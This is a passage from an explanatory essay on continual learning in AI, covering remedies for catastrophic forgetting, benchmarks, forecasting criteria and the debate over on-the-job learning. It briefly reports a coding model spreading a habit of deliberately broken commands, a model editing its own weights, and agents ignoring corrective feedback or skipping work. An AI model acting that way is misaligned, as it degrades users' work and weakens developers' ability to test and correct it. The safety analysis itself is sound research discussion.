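The oldest remedy is replay, mixing earlier examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, training on both examples together leads to (3, −1), because no other weights get both right. Developers routinely use replay, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that it scales badly, because a system with more experience has more to replay. Modern models also go through several rounds of training with different aims, and it is hard to replay all of them in the right proportions.

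Another approach puts a penalty on changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, estimates how sensitive the old answers are to each weight and resists changes accordingly. In the example, both weights matter equally to task A, so the method would look for the weights that minimise

$$(w_1-3)^2 + \lambda\left[(w_1-1)^2 + (w_2-1)^2\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ the result is (2, 1), which answers 3 on task A and 2 on task B, so each answer is off by one. A stronger penalty protects task A at the expense of task B, and a weaker one does the opposite. The method misses (3, −1) because it considers the weights one at a time, and so has no way to see that a fall in one could make up for a rise in the other. Keeping track of every pair would solve the toy problem, but for a trillion weights the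 number of pairs is hopeless.

Lin and colleagues try to keep new knowledge away from the old in the first place. They replaced part of one layer of a network with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each word of input uses only a few. When new material arrives, their method trains only the slots that the material uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. It scores slot $i$ as

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{b_i+1}$$

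where $c(i)$ is how often the new material used the slot, $|B|$ is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and $b_i$ is the number of those batches that used it. A slot that every general batch uses scores zero, since the logarithm of 1 is 0, and training leaves it alone. Such a slot probably does something general, such as handling grammar.

The researchers then taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and checked how well it still answered a different set of questions. Ordinary finetuning, which further trains all the weights, cut its score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, cut it by 71%. Sparse memory finetuning cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. However, the model was small, with 1.3 billion weights. It was also taught only isolated facts, so the experiment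 did not test whether a memory slot can hold judgement or habit. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) has since added memory layers to models that were already pretrained. It again found little forgetting, whereas models given full finetuning learned little and became much worse at solving school mathematics problems.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) observe that a standard language model has only two rates of change. The part that processes the context responds to every new word, while the part that holds long-term knowledge never changes after training. Human brains appear to consolidate memories at many rates in between. The researchers' experimental model, Hope, has a series of memory layers that update at different frequencies. Fast layers adapt and forget quickly, while slow layers retain information longer, so the model can partly recover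 what a fast layer has lost from a slower one.

Hope beat standard designs on several tests, and the work drew crowds at a large research conference. Transformer reported that specialists were more reserved. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less." The largest version of Hope had 1.3 billion weights, and the tests measured retention more than the ability to learn new skills in real settings. Behrouz told an investor he doubted that the design was already enough for continual learning.

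In a 2026 machine learning conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan suggests that remedies for catastrophic forgetting may partly come from abilities models already have. If a model can infer from context which task it is facing, training can target the weights that belong to that task.

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on very long series of tasks and measured how well they learned each new task, rather than how well they remembered earlier ones. Standard networks gradually got worse at learning, and after a couple of thousand tasks they did no better than a simple linear model like the one in the example above. More and more of their units had stopped contributing anything. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation,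 keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random values, which gives the network fresh units to learn with.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn from their own experience. He told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He may be right, but the 2024 experiments used small networks and studied how to keep the ability to learn, which is a different problem from keeping old knowledge. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-weight system that learns continually on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, but it has not done so yet.

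### Three distinctions that matter for risk

Systems that learn continually may differ greatly in how easily people can notice and undo a bad lesson. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* separates three properties, each a matter of degree.

Updates are unbounded if they can carry a system arbitrarily far from the version that its developer tested. Updates to a notes file limited to two pages are fairly tightly bounded, since the model reading it stays the same. Updates to Cursor's Composer are closer to unbounded. Cursor tests every version, but each starts from the previous one, and the published method doesn't limit how far a few hundred small updates could move the model in total.

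Updates are legible if people can read what the system has learned. An employee can open the accounts agent's file, see a wrong rule about credit notes and delete it. Present methods don't let anyone do this with the slots that sparse memory finetuning alters. But ten thousand terse notes may be unreadable in practice, and researchers may some day learn to read changes to weights. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* predicts that future systems will store lessons in both text and weights, because each is more efficient for some lessons.

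The third property is how widely a lesson is shared. A note in one firm's file affects only that firm, whereas Composer's updates reach everyone who uses the model. Useful discoveries and bad habits, such as the deliberately broken commands, therefore both spread within hours. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions specialised for particular organisations, which would make updates more specific to each organisation and multiply the number of different models in use.

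Most of the severe risks in that essay involve updates that are unbounded, hard to read and widely shared. Weight-based methods are more likely than text-based ones to produce such updates, but a careful developer could bound a weight update, for instance by keeping it in a small removable add-on such as a LoRA.

### What works in late 2026

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe in-context learning and memory features as already widely used, and changing the weights after deployment as a subject of research. That is still roughly true of products, except for Cursor's live training. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork come with rules for saving memories and skills, and the agents have some freedom over what to keep.

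Several groups have tried to measure how well the methods in use work. The difficulty is that a strong model may score highly without learning anything along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

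$$\hat g = \frac{r_{\text{experience}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that earns 0.2 out of 1 from a fresh start and 0.4 with experience has a gain of 25%. In one of the six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have cryptic names and where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It earns more if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong. Agents often kept their early beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

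The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the researchers tried with five ways of carrying experience forward, the results were:

| How GPT-5.4 carried experience forward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, automatic retrieval of stored facts | 20.2% | $18.30 |
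| Codex, history with automatic summaries | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, a "playbook" revised after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 did as well as plain context, and the margins of error for the top two are wide. The notepad's poor result is more interesting because the notepad is the method closest to the instruction file. When the researchers split the gains into reuse of old knowledge and adaptation to new conditions, Sonnet with a notepad was the best at reuse but slower to adapt, while the full-context version and Claude Code adapted fastest. So the trade-off between retaining old knowledge and learning new things appears even when no weights change. The test used models from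 the first half of 2026, covered only tens of problems in a row, and included no system that updates its weights.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 assignments of five stages each, in which later stages depend on earlier ones. In one assignment, an engineer's team uses an outdated processor design. The agent lists which later repairs affect the team's chips, adapts and tests some of them, and then writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the stages and finished all five in 23.3% of the assignments, even with feedback and a second attempt at each stage. This extra help raised the typical system's score by only about five percentage points.

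That score is harder to interpret than the gain in the other test. Each stage has about 27 criteria on average, and the work must meet all of them to pass. Failing a stage ends the assignment, so an agent may score low because the work is difficult, not because it forgot anything. Models released since would very likely score higher just by being better at the work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) applies the idea of a sequence to AI research. An agent carries out one machine learning project after another on a fixed budget, and the researchers measure whether what it kept from earlier projects changes how it starts, what it tries and how well it does.

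Methods for updating a model's weights are improving in the laboratory. Researchers at Georgia Tech made up elections, typhoons and football results for 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already know the answers. According to Inc. Russia, their method, Synapse, has one language model write practice articles, questions and mistaken answers about these events, and then trains another model on them. After this training, Google's open model Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% with a leading alternative. It was less reliable on exact figures such as wind speeds. Looking those up in a database still worked better, and the researchers recommend combining the two approaches.

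Models have also begun to change weights directly, without training. In November a group at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small model by editing 0.016% of its weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included people's earlier experiments of the same kind. Two weeks later a group led from the University of Illinois let an open model with 27 billion weights edit itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, while three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. The model ended five of the eight reported sessions in the main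 experiment by withdrawing its edit. Every session restarted from the original weights, so the model never built one improvement on another.

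## What would count as such a system having arrived

A model that edits its weights and then reverts to the originals is clearly not the learning system forecasters have in mind. Cursor's Composer, which keeps its updates and changes several times a day, is harder to classify. Either side of a bet on whether a learning system would exist by the end of 2026 could cite Composer as evidence that they had won.

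In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI, but was now arguing from ten requirements in one of his bets. Forrester thinks several of those requirements are closer to superintelligence. Huang and Marcus had not agreed on what to measure, so no measurement could have settled their disagreement.

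A forecast is useful only if people who disagree today would agree on the answer once the date comes. "Will anyone prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2030?" meets this standard because a proof either passes the checker or doesn't. Continual learning can be more or less effective, so somebody has to decide how effective it must be to count as having arrived, and a different choice can move the date by years.

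A badly chosen criterion can also mislead. In his reply to Patel, Kokotajlo described a gradual transition in which a developer adds a training run every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work. He expected a clumsy version in early 2027. Composer, a programming model, was already on a five-hour update cycle in March 2026. A question that asked only about daily weight updates would therefore have resolved "yes" almost a year early, even though Composer learns next to nothing from any one user.

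### Judging the work

Patel's own test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the system learns. He imagines hiring an AI video editor and asks whether, after six months, it understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. If the videos were good, it wouldn't matter whether the editor had stored what it learned in a text file or in new weights. The test also covers some situational understanding, since the editor has to know the channel and notice what works.

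Patel's test would be hard to settle, though. It covers any white-collar work, so a "yes" would require checking a great many occupations, while falling short in one is enough for a "no". The test also doesn't separate learning from talent. An AI editor that was brilliant on its first day and learned nothing might still match a person with six months' experience. Conversely, an agent that learned well would fail if it was confused or bad at working independently. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel in 2025, thought these were the main reasons agents of that time fell short of human programmers.

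*Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses interviews, a workshop and earlier research to identify eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most cognitive labour. AISI's summary discusses tasks whose results are hard to check, tasks that take people a long time, complex environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight.

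Adaptability is the closest to continual learning. AISI describes it as learning on the job, and some of the experts thought general AI would be impossible without it. AISI suggests watching for methods that let models adapt their own weights, especially once these methods move from lab demonstrations to real applications. For complex environments, it recommends field tests such as Anthropic's shop or the AI Village, where teams of agents try tasks such as raising money for charity.

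Forecasters can use these indicators to decide what to track, but the indicators set no thresholds for success. They also go out of date quickly. In 2025 AISI cited a doubling time of seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which implied month-long tasks by 2030. METR's figure in November 2026 was about 3.6 months. The experts considered a lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming, and AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough, so the list may leave out obstacles that sceptics would have put first.

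### Scoring memory separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on the tests that psychologists give to people. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten groups worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. One group is long-term memory storage. Four of its ten percentage points are for connecting new pieces of information, such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Three are for remembering the gist of something, such as how the user's draft novel ended, and three are for recalling something exactly, such as a grocery list.

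GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual workarounds for such gaps "capability contortions". For instance, a very large context window can substitute for long-term memory during an afternoon's work, but it takes a lot of computation and cannot hold weeks of accumulated experience.

Because the total is a sum, it can hide the gap. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on processing speed and nothing on memory still collects 9 points, and doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a total of 90% could go together with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together:

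$$(x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n)^{1/n}$$

A single score near zero sharply lowers a geometric mean. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on four kinds of working-memory task, so its ordinary average is about 44%, but its geometric mean is below 2%.

People grade these tests by hand, so the scores depend heavily on what the grader accepts. Many chat products can now save a grocery list and bring it up the next week. Hendrycks and colleagues regard looking up stored information as a substitute for memory, and ChatGPT already had a memory feature when GPT-5 scored zero. A more lenient grader would give such products some points today. In August 2026 the Hendrycks group's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zero is for a model from 2025.

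### Classifying the mechanism

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by where a lesson is stored and how long it lasts. At the first level, the lesson stays in the context window and disappears when the session ends. At the second, the system writes it to an outside store that later sessions can read. At the third, experience changes the system's parameters. They exclude one-off retraining by a user and new versions from a developer, because neither is continuous and autonomous. Composer is hard to classify under this rule because each update is a new version from the developer, but a standing routine produces several a day from users' reactions.

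Anyone with access to a product's design can usually determine its level easily, but the level doesn't show how good the product is.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses a different scale, which ranks agents by how much they decide for themselves. On the first of its five tiers, fixed rules determine what the agent saves and when. On the second, the agent makes those decisions and checks what it has learned. On the third, it does this in unfamiliar fields without people designing a new procedure for each. On the fourth, it plans its own research, and on the fifth, it also chooses its own research problems. Claude Cowork and Codex are on the first tier and show signs of the second. A forecaster who says "continual learning by 2028" could mean any of these tiers.

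### Measuring the gain

Benchmarks replace the grader's judgement with a number, such as the gain over a fresh start that Asawa and colleagues measure. In late November 2026, their public leaderboard still had the original twelve entries and none of the year's newer models. Two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for the largest gain, 24% of the possible improvement.

An average like that combines very uneven gains. Claude Code achieved 65% on forecasting furniture sales. The top-ranked system in the original results gained little at poker, software repairs or clinical studies, although experts had confirmed that there was something to learn in each task. A high gain also doesn't guarantee good work. Sonnet with a notepad gained 18.2%, but its overall results were only slightly better than those of GPT-5.4 with no memory. Nobody has yet measured how much a capable person would gain on these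 tasks. It might be 30% or 90%, so we can't yet say whether 24% is close to human learning.

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, test whether agents can keep up with a changing world. They replay the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. An agent can search the articles published so far, see how earlier questions turned out, and revise its forecasts on 330 events. For each question it can name several outcomes and give each a probability, and it receives

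$$\text{score} = 1 - \sum_o (p_o - y_o)^2$$

where $p_o$ is the probability it gave to outcome $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for what really happened and 0 for everything else. Suppose an agent gives 60% to the wrong candidate in an election and 20% to the winner. Its score is $1 - 0.36 - 0.64 = 0$, exactly what it would have got for making no forecast.

The best agent, GPT 5.5, ranked the right outcome first on 25% of the questions. Several open models scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining. Until the researchers added instructions to revise, two models made all their forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the rest of the three months. Agents also sometimes treated their own saved notes as established fact and became overconfident. Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1 improved over time only when Goel and colleagues added their own features to the software around the model, so the score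 partly measures that software. The agents see the world only through news articles, and by design their predictions can't change it, so a good score would show that a system can follow events, but not that it can act on them and learn from the result.

A single score after a long history is weak evidence of learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the same skill before a lesson, immediately after it, and again after a controlled change. Combining this approach with a copy of the system whose memory is reset could turn Patel's idea into a question that outsiders could settle. An AI system and a newly hired person would start the same job on the same day. Every month, judges who don't know whose work they are looking at would mark comparable assignments from the person, the AI system and the reset copy. The difference between the AI system's marks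 and the reset copy's would measure learning, and the system would meet the standard for that job once the judges could no longer rank the person above it. Everybody could agree on the result, although the organisers would still have to choose the jobs in advance, and ten jobs would not cover all white-collar work.

### The answer in December 2026

| Yardstick | Has it arrived? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
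| Pacchiardi and colleagues: lessons persist in an outside store | Yes | Memory features and skill files in ordinary products |
| AISI: adaptability and complex environments | Partly | Composer learns from live use; agents running shops have mixed results |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: long-term memory storage | No, on the latest published score | Zero for GPT-5, with no newer model graded |
| Patel: learns any white-collar job as a person would | No | Agents still fail at much ordinary professional work |

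The "yes" is well supported, but the standard it meets is low. By Pacchiardi and colleagues' third level, the answer would be "partly", and would depend mostly on how one classifies Composer.

AISI's indicators are marked "partly" because of real progress since 2025. A method for updating weights from use is now used outside the laboratory, though only in one narrow product, and Anthropic's shop went from losing money to rarely having a week at a loss. Luna's shop in San Francisco did much worse. Snorkel AI, which hosts the leaderboard of Asawa and colleagues, also lists results for office work. The best model on one set of professional assignments, Gemini 4 Argon, passes 21.2% of them. The best result on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks, is 44.3%. These results measure competence in complicated environments and show little about learning.

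One clear failure is enough to justify Patel's "no", and there are many. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the best agent finished fewer than a quarter of the five-stage assignments, and none of the six models Hong tried at Epoch AI met the standard for an employee. The "no" for memory storage is the least certain of the four. A regrading could well raise that score from zero to a few points, though probably not to all ten.

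### Prototype, laboratory, public

Even with a fixed pass mark, "arrived" can refer to a working prototype, to regular use inside an AI company, or to wide public use. One participant in a small survey of AI safety researchers gave a 40% chance of learning agents being in wide use within three years. The same person would have said about 65% for working prototypes held back by something like cost, reliability or security. Since wide use requires a working system, the two figures imply a 25% chance of a prototype that does not spread in time. They also imply that, once a prototype exists within the three years, its chance of wide use by the same deadline is

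$$\frac{0.40}{0.65} \approx 62\%$$

Two forecasts that seem to contradict each other may therefore come from the same beliefs, and which one matters depends on the purpose. An employer or a labour ministry needs the date of wide use, and AISI warns that adoption can lag well behind capability. People worried about an AI company automating its own research care most about use inside that company, which is the hardest to observe. Patel expects plenty of warning, because companies compete to release new methods quickly and the public should see a "broken early version" first. That is plausible for a method that sells, but less reassuring for one that is too expensive or too insecure to sell but still useful to the company's own researchers. It may remain unclear long after the event whether a forecast about such a method was right.

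Systems that store lessons in saved notes have already reached all three stages. For systems that store lessons in their weights, there are many prototypes and one clear public product, but outsiders know little about how much companies use such methods internally.

### Asking for both abilities

A system with continual learning and grounded situational understanding cannot arrive earlier than one that has only the slower of the two. Suppose each ability has a 50% chance of reaching its pass mark by a certain date. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

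$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$$

Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance that AI systems will understand their situation and a 50% chance that they will keep learning. The chance of a system with both abilities is 25% if the two are independent and 50% if they always come together. Forecasters who agree about each ability can therefore differ by a factor of two about the combination.

Full independence is implausible because both abilities depend on how fast AI progresses in general. Imagine that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that each ability has an 80% chance in the fast case and a 20% chance in the slow one. Each still has a 50% chance overall. Even if nothing else connects them, the chance of both is now

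$$0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 34\%$$

The abilities also help each other directly. Perceiving the results of its actions gives a system something to learn from, and remembering what it learned last month helps it understand its current situation. Luna, for example, would have understood its shop better if it had remembered its own staff rules.

The two abilities don't always come together. Composer learns continually but understands little about any one user's project, while a warehouse robot with fixed weights can understand its shelf well. A probability of about 40% that both arrive by the date seems more reasonable than either extreme. This would mean that if one has arrived by then, there is about an 80% chance that the other has too.

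The calculation applies only to forecasts about a single ability. Patel's video editor has to understand the channel as well as learn the job, so his median forecast of 2032 already covers much of both abilities. Multiplying that forecast's probability by a separate probability of situational understanding would count the same requirement twice.

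## Whether the most capable AI needs these abilities

Patel's video editor needs both abilities, but other work may not. A mathematician who forgot everything each night would be a very poor editor but might still prove a good theorem in a day. If AI companies can automate most jobs, or their own research, with fixed models that have little information about any particular workplace, it will matter much less when a learning system arrives.

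Patel argues that AI will not do most jobs until it can learn as it works. Skilled work depends on knowledge that people gain on the job, and he thinks developers can't train all of it into a model beforehand or fit it in a context window. Critics have disputed every step of this argument, and some people who accept all of it still think it has little bearing on how soon the most capable systems will arrive.

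Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that an AI employee would have to remember something from one week to the next. They disagree about whether long contexts and saved notes are enough, or the model's weights must also be updated with what it learns.

### What people learn only on the job

Patel wrote in June 2025 that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. His own editors got better without designed exercises, by noticing what the audience responded to and what he liked. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day but developers went on collecting training data, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. The models would be able to do many parts of a job tolerably but not replace the employee.

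Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, disagrees with the common reply that companies are merely slow to adopt new technology, which he calls an excuse. He notes that companies hire strangers all the time, although it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones, and that skilled immigrants soon find productive work, an example he takes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He argues that an AI system with a person's abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read the company's files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already worked well. This argument is persuasive about ability, but a firm may also hesitate over confidential data or over who is liable for mistakes, and better learning would not resolve either concern.

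Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, thought the bottleneck for most useful tasks was something other than learning on the job. At the time, agents working alone on software did worse than people given only three hours, which is too short to learn a job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts that Patel's own work is typical, since most white-collar hours go on much less personal tasks. He adds that firms could reorganise work around what models do well, instead of waiting for a model that can fill a job designed for a person. Patel had spent over a hundred hours on his AI tools, which is a lot for a podcaster but far less than it takes to train a doctor.

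These replies reduce the number of jobs the argument covers, but they don't answer it for the cases Patel cares about most, where the standard for good work exists mainly in one person's head. The dispute about jobs depends heavily on how much white-collar work is like that, and neither Patel nor Zvi has a measured figure for it.

### Training a skill in beforehand

Patel's December essay recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks this misses the difficulty, because each lab prepares slides in its own way, the next small task will be different again, and a separate training run for each would cost more than it saved. He accepts that developers should build in fluency with browsers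 and other common tools once, for everyone.

Patel added a second difficulty in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. For reinforcement learning to work well, a computer must be able to check the result, and the model must also attempt the task a great many times from an identical starting point, so that training can isolate which choices led to success. Patel calls a skill that allows this "grindable". Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each receive the same copy of a program with the same missing feature. Ordering something from Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents repeating one purchase. Developers can build imitations of Slack or Gmail for practice, but so far this takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this partly explains why models improved faster at programming than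 at using ordinary software.

Training a model to win elections is even harder. The official result is easy to check, but it takes months to arrive, and nobody can rerun the campaign with one speech changed. The same goes for building a company or winning a court case. Models learn very little from each training example, so in these fields they would run out of examples long before they became good.

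Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed give a more general reason, which they call the big world hypothesis. They told Sequoia Capital that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains all the other agents. Any agent therefore works with rough approximations and has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. They think simulators don't help much, because people have to understand a problem before they can simulate it. To build a drone that navigates by echolocation, for example, experts would first have to work out what the training data should look like. When the interviewer objected that some companies train self-driving cars largely in simulation, Javed replied that engineers kept correcting those simulators against real roads, so people were doing the continual learning.

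*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes the hypothesis by treating an agent as a program that runs inside the same computer as its environment. Such an agent is limited whatever its size. The paper proves that this is equivalent to facing a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states. The agent therefore always has more to learn, but the proof doesn't show that learning more matters for a job like bookkeeping. People are also tiny compared with the world, and employers don't require them to perform optimally.

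The developers are betting that a model trained in enough different environments will acquire a general skill of adapting to new ones, which it can then use within a single session. Patel regards this as an open question. His test is whether such a model, placed in Texas politics in 1948, could give better advice on winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson, who won it. His evidence against the bet is thin. It is mainly a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it.

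*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from November 2025, made the much stronger claim that no system that learns as slowly as DeepMind's AlphaStar could do research. AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league of the video game StarCraft II, over 2,500 times a generous estimate of a professional's practice. The essay also asked why language models had never produced one correct new idea in any field. They have since done so, in the proofs of 2026. A system can evidently learn very slowly in training and still reason well about a new problem afterwards.

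Frequent new models might be another substitute. Zvi argued in February 2026 that models as a group keep learning, since a better one appears every few months. He added that a firm that trained its own lessons into a model's weights would have to start again with each new model or stay a version behind. The blogger nathom answers in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* that monthly retraining improves a model's general understanding of how things work but not its knowledge of what is happening in one place. In the accounts office, a new version might know more about credit notes in general, but not which supplier is disputing which bill this week. This is a good objection to relying on new versions alone, but a new version that inherits good notes might have both kinds of knowledge.

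### Six months in a context window

If an employee takes six months to become productive, perhaps a model could keep a record of those six months in its context. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how many tokens this would take. A million tokens cover at most half an hour of work recorded as screenshots, so six months of office hours would take nearly two billion. If text and audio are enough, several months might fit into about 40 million. Whether the experience fits therefore depends largely on how much of the job has to be recorded visually.

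Memory is the other constraint. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in its context, so that it need not process the whole text again for each new word. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, Patel puts this at 320 kilobytes a token. At 40 million tokens, that makes

$$40{,}000{,}000 \times 320\ \text{KB} \approx 12.8\ \text{TB}$$

The model's weights take about 0.14 TB, so the memory of one job would be about 90 times the size of the model. Engineers have since found ways to store much less per token, and Patel doubts that storage is the decisive obstacle. He objects more to keeping everything. A person who learns a job forgets most of the detail and keeps the intuitions, and he thinks this compression is part of what makes the knowledge useful.

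Notes take far less room but lose more information. In 2025 Patel compared them to teaching the saxophone by having each student make one attempt, leave at the first mistake, and hand written instructions to the next. Javed gives a similar example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk by looking at their feet, and reading an instruction to do so would not have spared them the practice.

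Zvi isn't convinced by Patel's saxophone analogy. He argues that a user can give a model hundreds of thousands of words of instructions, let it build tools, and restart it from the same state as often as necessary. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. This refutes Patel if the goal is a good performance, which is mostly what employers want, but it misses his point if the goal is a system that learns to play.

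By early 2026, this side had better examples. The policy writer Dean Ball reported giving Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project. The model looked through his earlier projects, found a data-processing step that had caused trouble two months before, and planned for it. A junior engineer learns such things over months, and Ball saw no need for a breakthrough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a similar improvement in judgement. Kimi K2.5 kept bringing a saved note about apples into unrelated conversations, while Claude ignored it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had predicted in 2025 that language models would never learn as people do, but that enough context would make the difference invisible.

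However, programming is the easiest case for notes, because almost everything a programmer does leaves a written record. In 2025, Patel said he expected summaries to fail mainly outside software. Samuel Hammond, another policy writer, calls in-context learning almost all you need, but he too expects developers to turn the context's contents into small weight changes between sessions. The agents that Asawa and colleagues tested improved only modestly with experience, with or without a notepad.

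Insiders disagree as well. In the summer of 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sided with Patel, according to Transformer. Amodei has reason to hope he is right because his company sells fixed models, but he also sees research that outsiders don't.

### Concepts that no one taught the model

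Byrnes goes further than Patel and thinks even an unlimited context window would not be enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) and the discussion below it, he proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and ask it hard questions the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts the model would fail.

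His reason is that a model computes each token in a fixed number of steps. It passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. In linear algebra, a reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. If the weights contain none of this, the model has to work out all of these concepts in one pass, and then do it again for the next token. A student who spends a month on the same books, by contrast, changes her brain as she studies, so by the fourth week she can understand a sentence that made no sense to her in the first.

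One reader replied that once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation into its own context, and the early layers can start from that explanation on the next pass. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write the explanations that help it most. Byrnes answered that such notes would add no more than another textbook in the context. He knew of nobody who had run the experiment, so this part of the dispute rests on intuitions about what a pass through the layers can do.

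Byrnes also rules out the shortcut of training a model on records of somebody learning in the hope that it picks up the process. For example, a game-playing program might improve over a million rounds, changing its weights each time. A model with fixed weights that imitates it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes without changing itself. It might do this for a few rounds, but he does not believe it could do so for a million.

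The reader also argues that AI research may need little learning of this depth, because models already acquire the concepts of statistics, programming and machine learning in training. This objection does more than the first to weaken the conclusions people draw from the argument. Byrnes warns against concluding that language models are stupid or can't lead to superintelligence. He disputes the idea that a data centre full of fixed models, sealed off for a hundred years, would develop whole new sciences, as a sealed community of human geniuses would.

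Yann LeCun emphasizes prediction. In a 2022 proposal, he observed that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and attributed this to a world model the teenager already has. He argued that neither larger language models nor reward alone would supply such a model. On this view, a system that understood its surroundings would learn quickly as a result, so the two missing abilities are nearly the same.

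Sutton agrees that planning with a learned model is important, but he overstated the case when he told Sequoia Capital that the field had no instance of it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 plans a robot arm's movements with a model it learned from video. Patel mentions EfficientZero, which after two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game would probably beat a human novice, because it simulates dozens of games for each real move. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with concepts it discovered for itself, is harder to refute. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that sufficiently capable agents need some kind of world model, but it doesn't settle whether developers have to design one, as LeCun proposes, or whether ordinary training produces one that is good enough.

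### Getting one person's lesson into the weights

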